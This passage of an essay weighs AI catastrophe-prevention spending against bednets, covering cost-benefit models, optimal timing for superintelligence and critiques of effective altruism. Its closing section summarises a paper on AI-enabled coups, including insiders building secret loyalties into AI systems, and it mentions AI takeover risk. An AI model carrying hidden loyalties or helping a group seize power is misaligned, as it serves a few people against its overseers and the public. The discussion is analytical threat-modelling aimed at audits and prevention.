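Governments may also be willing to act. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or limit a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, though both were already on the market. Such intervention makes it more plausible that research and advocacy could affect the outcome, but governments may also act without a donor's help.

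None of this comes close to establishing 1%, but the argument still works with a much lower figure. With 10¹⁴ future lives and a 0.1% risk, a billion would match bednets if it removed one part in 400,000 of the risk. It seems reasonable to expect a carefully spent billion to do more than that, provided it doesn't backfire. A donor who expects a much shorter future needs the figure to be close to 1%, so the lack of evidence is a serious problem for her.

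Where the money goes probably matters more than the average return on it. If the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, as Hubinger suggests, donors should pay for research. But Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much competition constrains them and could stop on their own. If he is right, a billion dollars of technical research might achieve less than a much smaller sum spent on persuading governments or the companies to slow down.

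## Is AI risk a priority if only people alive today count?

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the eight billion people alive now, so even someone who gives no weight to future generations has a reason to prevent it. Whether she should put it ahead of other causes depends on how many lives the same money would save elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which saves 80,000 of those eight billion lives in expectation. The same money spent on bednets saves 250,000, about three times as many.

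Those figures put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%. If it is 10%, and $1 billion still averts a hundredth of it, AI work saves 8 million lives, or 32 times as many as bednets. The two are equal at a risk of about 0.3%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament was barely above that level, while the typical AI researcher is well above it. (Some of these forecasts run to 2100, by which time most people alive today will have died of something else.)

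How much the spending reduces the risk matters as much as how large the risk is. The table uses the earlier assumption that each doubling of annual spending removes the same share of the risk.

| Annual spending before the extra $1 billion | Share of the risk removed | Risk at which AI work matches bednets |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 1% | 0.3% |
| $300 million | 0.41% | 0.8% |
| $3 billion | 0.08% | 3.8% |
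| $30 billion | 0.009% | 34% |

Counting years of life instead of lives slightly favours bednets. If a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years and the average person has 40 left, the 0.3% in the first row becomes 0.5%. The calculation covers only catastrophes that kill everyone, so it leaves out takeovers in which people survive without power, and lasting dictatorships, most of whose victims are not yet born. It also adds up tiny chances, which critics of aggregation reject.

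A donor who counts only living people and puts the risk at 5% may still choose AI work, but she has to care much more about whether the estimates are right than a donor who counts 10¹⁴ future lives. Her choice would be wrong if she had overestimated the risk, or the effect of the money, by more than a factor of 16, while the other donor could overestimate either by a factor of thousands and still be right to prefer AI work.

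### What a government would pay

Bednets are an unusually cheap way to save lives. Rich countries routinely spend far more than $4,000 to save one of their own citizens, and by that standard they may be neglecting AI risk. Shulman and Thornley make this case for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

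The analysis starts from how much people will pay for safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million in its main estimate and about $7 million in its lowest.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade, which gives the average American a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

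They then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these measures to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year, as though the whole benefit arrived at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion. Americans alive today would receive about $517 billion of that, which is still more than the measures would cost.

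These are their cautious assumptions. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also use the department's main figure for the value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This claim is plausible if the risk is as high as Ord thinks, because the measures would need to remove only about 5% of it. If the risk is a tenth as high, they would have to remove more than half.

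AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, and that part is easier to justify than the rest. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by one in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1% per decade, so the spending would need to eliminate about 1/700 of that risk.

Passing this test doesn't put catastrophe prevention ahead of bednets. Together, the measures would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each, or 20 times what it costs to save a life with bednets. A government that values a citizen's life at $7 million should readily pay that, but a donor who cares equally about people everywhere would do better to fund bednets, unless the measures work much better than cautiously estimated or she picks out the most effective ones.

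### What is left for longtermism

Shulman and Thornley care about the far future, but they think it should play only a limited role in government policy. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by the present generation is worth a slight reduction in the risk of extinction. That could justify policies no democracy would keep for long, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else so that they could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe.

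They also think this policy would reduce existential risk only slightly more than following cost-benefit analysis would, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure reduces risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first would remove half a percentage point of risk, and the other would then remove only a quarter of a point.

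The two approaches differ more over refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today, so the ordinary test gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley would let longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to want refuges, and then count what citizens are willing to pay for them. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. People's views on extinction seem open to argument. In one survey Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

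The claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis achieves almost as much is least convincing when applied to slowing AI down. A long delay might greatly reduce the risk, but it might also deprive living people of new medicines and higher incomes. The delay could then fail a cost-benefit test and still be the most important measure from a longtermist's point of view.

### Jones's models

The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion to Shulman and Thornley's. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

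In the model, a society that cares only about its present members divides its income between consumption and reducing a single future risk of extinction. If it spends a share s of its income on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests that η is at least 0.01, that δ is about 1%, and that V is at least 180. The right-hand side is then 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

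A fuller version of the model assumes that some of the risk cannot be removed and that spending has diminishing returns. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP in every year of the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. Jones also ran the model many times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged over 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in most runs.

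For the United States, 15.8% of GDP is more than $4 trillion a year, thousands of times what the AI safety field now spends. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact figure. The result also depends on the risk being fairly high. If the main case's other assumptions are unchanged, the best share falls to zero once the risk is below about 0.24%, so this society would spend nothing at Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.1%.

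Jones's main case implies that the first $1 billion of American spending removes about 0.001% of the risk, far less than the 1% they assume. Even if the risk were 10%, that would save only about 10,000 of the eight billion people alive, so an impartial donor should buy bednets instead. The model still justifies enormous spending because it assigns each life a value 2,500 times the cost of saving one with bednets.

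### The people who would die waiting

AI might save lives as well as endanger them. In an earlier paper, "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. Houlden's "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (2024) added the options of pausing to work on safety and of growing without advanced AI, and both weakened the case for accepting high risks.

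About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 62 million more deaths. That is about 0.8% of the people alive today, so a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points to prevent more deaths among them than it caused. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, a reduction of about 0.08 points would be enough.

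Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, studies this trade-off in detail, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison many writers make, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will die anyway.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of living that long gives a life expectancy of 42 years, just above the original 40. Launching superintelligence immediately therefore gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only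 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

Waiting may be better than either choice, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. The table gives some results.

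| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. But in the model 2.5% of people die during that year, so the gain and the loss cancel.

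Here the model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant annual death rate of 2.5%, which gives the right average lifespan, but the current rate is 0.8%. If the rate stayed there, the formula would give an optimal wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. Because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, the best wait would be somewhat shorter than eleven years, but still several years.

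Bostrom adds that the best delay is usually longer if people give less weight to later years of life, or if they dislike gambling with their lives. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. The best delay is shorter if life would be better after superintelligence. If some other advance slowed ageing first, people would lose less by waiting, and a delay of decades might make sense.

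He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

People who agreed about the risk of AI would still disagree about when to launch it. An 85-year-old may have no chance of a longer life without an early launch, while a healthy child can wait until the risk is lower. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

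### Bostrom's critics

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence, and he finds its accelerationism abhorrent. A commenter on the paper expected people to quote it as a general case for speed, although its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the present-focused view as a complete ethics, and was examining one part of a more complicated view.

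That is a fair defence of the project, but the 97% figure is still easy to misuse. It is based on a comparison of average life expectancies, and the average would be the same if a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Hardly anyone would accept that. The figure also depends on the assumption that a successful launch would give everyone the new medicine, including people who can't afford bednets today.

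Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, partly because a pause might go wrong in practice. It could move AI development into military programmes or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. It could also let computing power accumulate, making progress more sudden when the pause ended. He thinks a leading company that paused only for as long as its head start lasted would run fewer of these risks than a government moratorium, but companies' leads are now a few months at most. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they matter less if the alternative is a launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone.

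### How long a delay each view would accept

Someone who counts future people should accept a much longer delay. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, a year's delay that loses 62 million lives is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 1.6 million. Someone who counts only the living needs a reduction thousands of times larger. But if the risk of extinction will stay at 20% per century, there are only about 50 billion future lives to protect, and a year's delay must lower the risk by about 0.12 percentage points to be worthwhile.

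Both views can still support a short pause. If two years of testing would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, both favour the delay, even if superintelligence would end all deaths immediately. They differ on whether to keep waiting once safety research has slowed and each further year lowers the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

Those who publicly called in 2026 for the AI race to be slowed or halted could therefore argue from either view, depending on how long a halt they want and how high they think the risk is. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban, which might outlast most people now alive. But they also think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. If they are right, a long wait is better even under Bostrom's own model, provided that research steadily lowers the risk. Much of their disagreement with him is about how great the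 danger is rather than whose lives count.

A selfish developer may be willing to take more risk than either view recommends for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more. Safety research might then persuade such people to launch AGI sooner, and so fail to reduce the overall risk.

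Most people care about others as well as themselves, and many want their grandchildren to have a world to live in. Bostrom thinks such concern may roughly cancel out, since the young also care about their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait. But people can also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. If governments count these wishes in their decisions, as Shulman and Thornley propose, they could accept a longer delay than their citizens' life expectancy alone would justify, without giving independent weight to people who don't yet exist.

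## Does effective altruism neglect justice, politics and power?

The comparisons with bednets all measure how much welfare a sum of money buys. Many critics, most of them on the political left, object to this framing. They say that the method overlooks institutions, that its impartial standpoint distorts moral judgement, that it treats what people are owed as a mere benefit to them, and that it lets a few donors and experts decide for everyone. All four complaints often appear in the same article, but a reply to one may not answer the others.

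### Changing institutions

In "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" (2015), a review of MacAskill's first book, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan complained that effective altruists take the world as given and look for small improvements within it. "What's the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary?" she asked, and doubted that anyone could work it out. Iason Gabriel developed this worry about measurement in "Effective Altruism and Its Critics" (2017). If trials can show that bed nets save lives but not what a campaign for land reform would achieve, an evaluator who relies on trials will recommend nets even if the campaign would do more good.

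Alice Crary's *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) offers some evidence that effective altruism neglects systemic change. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities on effective altruist principles, gave its two highest ratings to nine organisations in 2019. At least eight of them worked on farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator explained that it was more confident in assessing short-term improvements than in assessing attempts to change the whole system. Crary fears that such improvements may help industrial farming to survive.

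In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), Jeff McMahan replies that a person can decide only what she herself will do, given what others will in fact do. She could try to change her country's institutions, but her chance of helping anyone that way may be much lower. He compares the critics to someone who condemns a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of ending it.

This answer is good for one donor but worse for a movement. Suppose 1,000 people have $4,000 each. If they all buy bed nets, they save about 1,000 lives. If at least 800 of them fund a campaign for public clinics, the campaign succeeds and saves 5,000. A donor who expects the rest to buy nets should buy nets too, since her money alone would not make the campaign succeed. Each donor then does the most good she can given what the others do, but together they save about 1,000 people when they could have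 saved 5,000.

A grant-maker that spends a billion dollars a year doesn't have this problem, because it can pay for the whole campaign. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, expects that the large funders would do so if shown good evidence. He also argues that if the total evidence, including the history of movements such as civil rights, suggests that attempting systemic change would do more good in expectation, then effective altruist principles recommend the attempt. If the evidence doesn't suggest this, critics have no grounds for calling the attempt the better option.

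The dilemma works against anyone who thinks political change would do more good, but not against someone who thinks we owe it to people whether or not it does the most good. It also leaves open whether effective altruists have looked hard enough at political change. Richard Pettigrew's *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, on a 2023 collection of critical essays edited by Carol Adams, Crary and Lori Gruen, points out that longtermists already back projects that raise the chance of a wonderful future from one very small probability to another. Revolutionaries recommend the same kind of bet. Effective altruists can answer that revolutions often end terribly, but a donor who gives to AI safety based on a guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk can hardly dismiss political reform for being hard to measure.

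Bias towards the measurable is therefore a fault in how effective altruism is practised, and it is more common in work on poverty and animals than in work on AI. Pettigrew suspects that longtermism is narrow in a different way, because the futures it considers tend to come from science fiction or from a few prominent people. He thinks liberation movements have thought harder about other ways to organise a society.

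McMahan finds some economists' criticisms much stronger than the philosophers'. Angus Deaton and others argue that foreign charities can undermine the public services that poor countries need. Aid can also help a dictator stay in power by keeping discontent low, and free his own money for weapons. If these factual claims are true of bednets, the case for bednets is weaker than GiveWell's figures suggest. But the criticisms aren't specific to effective altruism. When the philosopher Leif Wenar made a similar case against the movement in 2024, John Q (2024), in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, noted that Wenar's argument applied equally to government aid and older charities.

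### The point of view of the universe

Crary thinks adding social movements to effective altruism's list of options would not fix it, because its mistake is the standpoint from which it compares them. Effective altruists try to judge from what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, where nobody's attachments count for more than anyone else's. Crary draws on Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and other women who studied philosophy at Oxford around the Second World War. She takes from them the view that values are real features of the world, but that only someone with the right experience and sensitivity can see them. For example, a visitor to a segregated town might notice that a theatre has two equally good entrances without recognising that separating people this way is an insult.

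Foot also argued that benevolence, which aims at other people's welfare, is only one virtue among several, and that justice sometimes requires something else. Suppose a judge refuses to convict an innocent man, and an angry mob then injures ten people. A consequentialist can admire the judge but will still say that things turned out worse than if he had convicted. Foot denied that there is any standpoint outside the virtues from which the result is morally worse. If she was right, "the most good" can't serve as a general target for action. Crary concludes that effective altruists must give up their project or completely rethink it.

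McMahan's main reply to critics of impartiality is that their argument proves too much. If having my own life to lead excuses me from saving a stranger, it should also weaken my reason not to kill her. This addresses Williams's argument about integrity, as critics usually read it. Crary's complaint is instead about knowledge. She says that people who abstract from history and circumstance can't see which relationships are unjust, so they will misjudge what matters however willing they are to make sacrifices.

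Chappell replies to Crary that effective altruists have tried to estimate how bad human extinction would be, and asks why the harms of racism should be any harder to estimate, even roughly. Crary could agree that the two are alike and reject both estimates. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she calls it an "empty gesture" to assert that additional happy people make the world better, because she doesn't think it makes sense to ask in the abstract whether they do.

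Her critique undermines less of effective altruism than she suggests. She allows that we can speak of better and worse results within benevolence. Someone who has decided to protect children from malaria can therefore still ask which charity protects more of them, and much of GiveWell's work consists of answering such questions. Her critique does cast doubt on the attempt to compare children's lives, prison reform and the survival of humanity on a single scale, which the argument for putting AI first requires.

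Pettigrew disputes her view that effective altruists are detached. In his experience, they feel more dismay than most people at the suffering of strangers, and no less at the suffering of those they love. He calls this a view from everywhere. His example is Singer, who paid for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease and later said it was probably not the best use of the money. At a typical British price of £800 a week, five years of care would cost about £200,000, which Pettigrew reckons could have prevented the deaths of fifty children. Someone who cares about all fifty children as well as his mother has to find some way to weigh their lives against her care.

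Pettigrew accepts that people often know things about their own lives that outsiders miss. Two contributors to the collection report that campaigns to promote imitation meat do little in poor neighbourhoods in the United States or outside the cities of Brazil, where people can't afford it and shops don't sell it. But Pettigrew rejects the stronger suggestion that local knowledge makes other evidence unnecessary, because societies are hard to understand even for the people who live in them.

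Crary and Singer publicly debated effective altruism in July 2024. Crary (2024), in *Open to Debate*, said the movement should be abandoned. Chappell (2024), in *The Singer/Crary EA Debate*, complained that when Singer said something reasonable, Crary would reply that he couldn't really be an effective altruist in her sense. If so, they disagree partly about what counts as effective altruism.

### What people are owed

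*Money, Justice, and Effective Altruism*, an essay by the philosopher Stephen Darwall in *Liberties*, opens with John Stuart Mill's admission that the idea of justice had always been among the strongest obstacles to utilitarianism. Darwall had explained the obstacle in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If someone is standing on your foot, you could tell him that there would be less pain in the world if he moved, which is a reason for anyone to help shift him. Or you could demand that he get off, because it is your foot and he has no right to be there. That demand is yours to make, and he wrongs you if he ignores it.

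In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) objects that Singer's analogy of a child drowning in a pond leaves out the institutions that made the onlooker rich and others poor. If unjust institutions have taken something from poor people, they can demand it back as creditors, and a rich person who returns some of it isn't being generous. Such a debt is also owed to particular people, so a thief who took $100 from one woman can't clear his debt by giving $100 to another who needs it more.

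This objection targets the principles, at least when effective altruists say that only welfare matters. Boston Review quotes Karnofsky as saying, of justice and liberty as ends in themselves, "those aren't things we're interested in". A passage from Beckstead's thesis shows the danger. He suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, and so more influence on the future. He was comparing effects, and he didn't claim that anyone has less moral worth. But a theory that counts only benefits doesn't rule out, in principle, ranking people by how useful their survival would be.

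One reply is to apply effective altruism's method to justice. Crisp and Pummer's *Effective Justice* (2020) considers a parallel project that would try to reduce injustice as cost-effectively as possible. This shows that caring about justice is no excuse for wasting money, but someone who is owed justice could still object if another person's claim was met first because it cost less.

Berkey (2024), in *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations*, argues that effective giving is a fitting response to global injustice, because poor people are unjustly disadvantaged and putting this right requires moving resources from the rich to uses that improve poor people's lives. He thinks such giving is often among the best ways for rich people to meet the obligations they incur by benefiting from injustice. This is persuasive for bednets and cash transfers, but much less so for AI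 safety. If a donor owes some of her money to people who are poor now, she can't settle that debt by protecting people who may live in a thousand years, even if doing so is worth 4,000 times as much.

How much this matters for AI depends on the size of the debt. Chappell suggests that people could first meet their special obligations, provided these have limits, and then do as much good as possible with what is left. A donor who owed a tenth of her income to the poor could give the next tenth to AI work without wronging them. But someone who believed that rich countries owed poor ones most of their wealth would think those countries had little left for AI work or other causes.

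Fairness raises a related problem. Mark Goldring, the head of Oxfam in Britain, once said that his charity shouldn't work only where schooling is cheap, because that would abandon children in places such as South Sudan. Chappell replies with an example in which the same money educates 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more children without a school, and he thinks individuals matter, not groups. Goldring's defenders can say that the South Sudanese children are worse off and should have priority, but to justify choosing South Sudan, a place for one of them would have to count for more than ten times as much as a place for a Bangladeshi child.

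Pettigrew admits that the movement can be paternalistic, because it spends much more on measuring how to improve people's lives than on asking them what they want. But GiveWell long recommended GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor families to spend as they like. GiveWell also funded a survey of people in Ghana and Kenya in 2019, and put more weight on saving children's lives as a result. Nobody can survey people who will live thousands of years from now.

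### Who gets to decide?

Gwilym David Blunt argues in "The Gates Foundation, Global Health and Domination" (2022) that power can be objectionable even when it is used well. He draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind and nobody could stop him. A health ministry that depends on a foundation's money is in a similar, though less extreme, position, since the country's citizens can't vote the foundation out.

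The objection applies to any very large philanthropy, including the Gates Foundation, which is much larger than any effective altruist funder. Effective altruism may strengthen the objection by getting many donors to follow the same few evaluators. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* describes these evaluators as king-makers in animal advocacy, and says that charities there keep quiet about their doubts and change their missions to earn a good rating.

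Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp applied a similar criticism to the study of existential risk in "Democratising Risk" (2021). They argued that a small, unrepresentative group dominated the field and shared contestable assumptions, including total utilitarianism and the belief that a good future requires very advanced technology. Such a group may define catastrophe in a way that most people wouldn't accept, and then take risks on everyone's behalf to avoid it. They wanted the field to include more people and more theories, and the public to have a say in which risks to run.

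In reply to complaints about billionaires, Chappell argues that since they exist, it is better for them to spend their money well than badly. If philanthropy did more harm than good, effective altruist principles would imply that they should pay extra tax instead. He sees no conflict between encouraging billionaires to give well and trying to change the system that made them so rich. This is right as advice to billionaires, but it doesn't answer Blunt's objection that they shouldn't have so much power in the first place.

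The objection is harder to answer when applied to AI, and harder to act on. Someone who decides that a 1% risk of extinction is acceptable decides for eight billion people who never agreed to it. This criticism applies more to AI developers than to donors to AI safety, and a donor who avoided the subject would leave the decision to the developers. A more democratic process could still neglect future people, because they can't vote.

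### What does FTX show?

Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. According to Crary, MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, and advised him to "earn to give", that is, to take a highly paid job to donate more. MacAskill later advised the FTX Future Fund, which committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another organisation he advised.

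The fraud broke the movement's stated rules, since Pummer and MacAskill's definition of effective altruism rules out violating moral constraints. MacAskill pointed this out soon after the collapse. One donor's dishonesty can't show that expected value is the wrong way to compare charities. Critics can reply that a constraint in a definition is no use if people who are used to maximising stop feeling bound by it.

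Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk is more revealing than his dishonesty, because the constraint doesn't cover risk-taking. In a 2022 interview, Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths has risen by 22%, but the chance that any are left is only about one in 840. An expected-value maximiser with no upper limit on value has no reason to stop. Most effective altruists would refuse the bet, and the collapse of FTX showed why they need a principle for when to refuse.

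The affair shows more about the movement's practice. Time reported in 2023 that several people had warned leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre, found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud, and Effective Ventures agreed to return almost $27 million. Even so, a movement that prides itself on assessing risk had come to rely on one man's fortune without adequate checks. Other charities have had criminal donors, but such checks are more pressing for effective altruism because earning to give treats the donor's career as part of the good work.

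### Does talk of catastrophe hide present harms?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres connect these complaints to AI in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The name is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, whose roots they trace to eugenics. They argue that these movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that companies use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to escape responsibility for the harm they do now. Gebru and Torres cite biased systems, low pay for workers who label data, and the use of artists' work without consent. They want developers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, and to stop trying to build a single system that does everything.

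The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that this language draws attention from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and published the results in 2025 as "Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms". Different groups read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In general, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

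The experiments are good evidence against the claim that the public has room for only one worry about AI. But reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage, and the experiments couldn't measure how legislators spend their time or where foundations send their money. Money and research time spent on one project can't be spent on another. Still, one law can address both concerns. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems used in hiring and credit as well as the most capable general models.

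The evidence is also mixed for the charge that talk of catastrophe serves the AI industry. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Such statements make a product sound powerful, and strict licensing could keep small competitors out. But some of the companies that should gain from fear of extinction have opposed regulation that such fear could encourage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill, passed by California's legislature in 2024, that would have required developers to guard against catastrophes. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that began with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict state rules on AI.

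Companies can benefit from an argument whether or not it is sound. Gebru and Torres propose giving up the attempt to build general AI systems, which would reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than most safety research would.

### Money from AI companies

The movement's personal and financial ties to AI companies are unusually close. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky, then its head, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky and both Amodeis are now at Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, invested early in Anthropic, as did Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety.

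Those involved tend to play down the connection. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term effective altruism, which she called "a bit of an outdated term". Moskovitz has reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle so that he will not profit from them.

Giving the shares away removes the donor's personal motive, but the charities still depend on the company. The same is true of the Anthropic founders' promise to give away most of their equity. Suppose a foundation that holds shares in an AI company must choose between funding research the company could use and funding a campaign to halt AI development. A successful halt would shrink the foundation's budget for every other cause. Its staff might make the right choice anyway, but outsiders would have reason to doubt that they had.

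Both the left and people who want less regulation have attacked the movement's influence on policy. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. Horizon says it sets no policy agenda for its fellows. In October 2025, David Sacks, who was advising Donald Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that the company had supported exempting small firms from California's new safety law, which suggests it was not trying to crush start-ups.

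Funding experts to work in government is normal in Washington, and other industries and foundations do it too. It is less usual for the same circle of people to fund the research on a danger, advise the government about it and own part of a company that is creating it. This doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger, but it does mean that a donor should give less weight to their agreement with one another and more to evidence from people with nothing to gain.

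### Power as one of the risks

Longtermists who worry about a lasting dictatorship share much of the critics' concern about unaccountable power. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people could use advanced AI to seize a country. Leaders might no longer need human soldiers and officials. Someone at an AI company might build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. One group might also have sole use of AI abilities, such as hacking and strategic planning, that give it an overwhelming advantage. The paper recommends independent audits for secret loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems, so that no single group controls them.

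Some longtermist proposals could concentrate power. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) considers whether civilisation might one day need worldwide surveillance to stop individuals from using a very destructive technology, though he also warns that such a system could entrench a tyranny. Strict limits on who may build advanced AI raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a licensing scheme left only two or three companies in the field, it might reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of a takeover by humans. Longtermists have to count that against the scheme even if they don't value democracy for its own sake.
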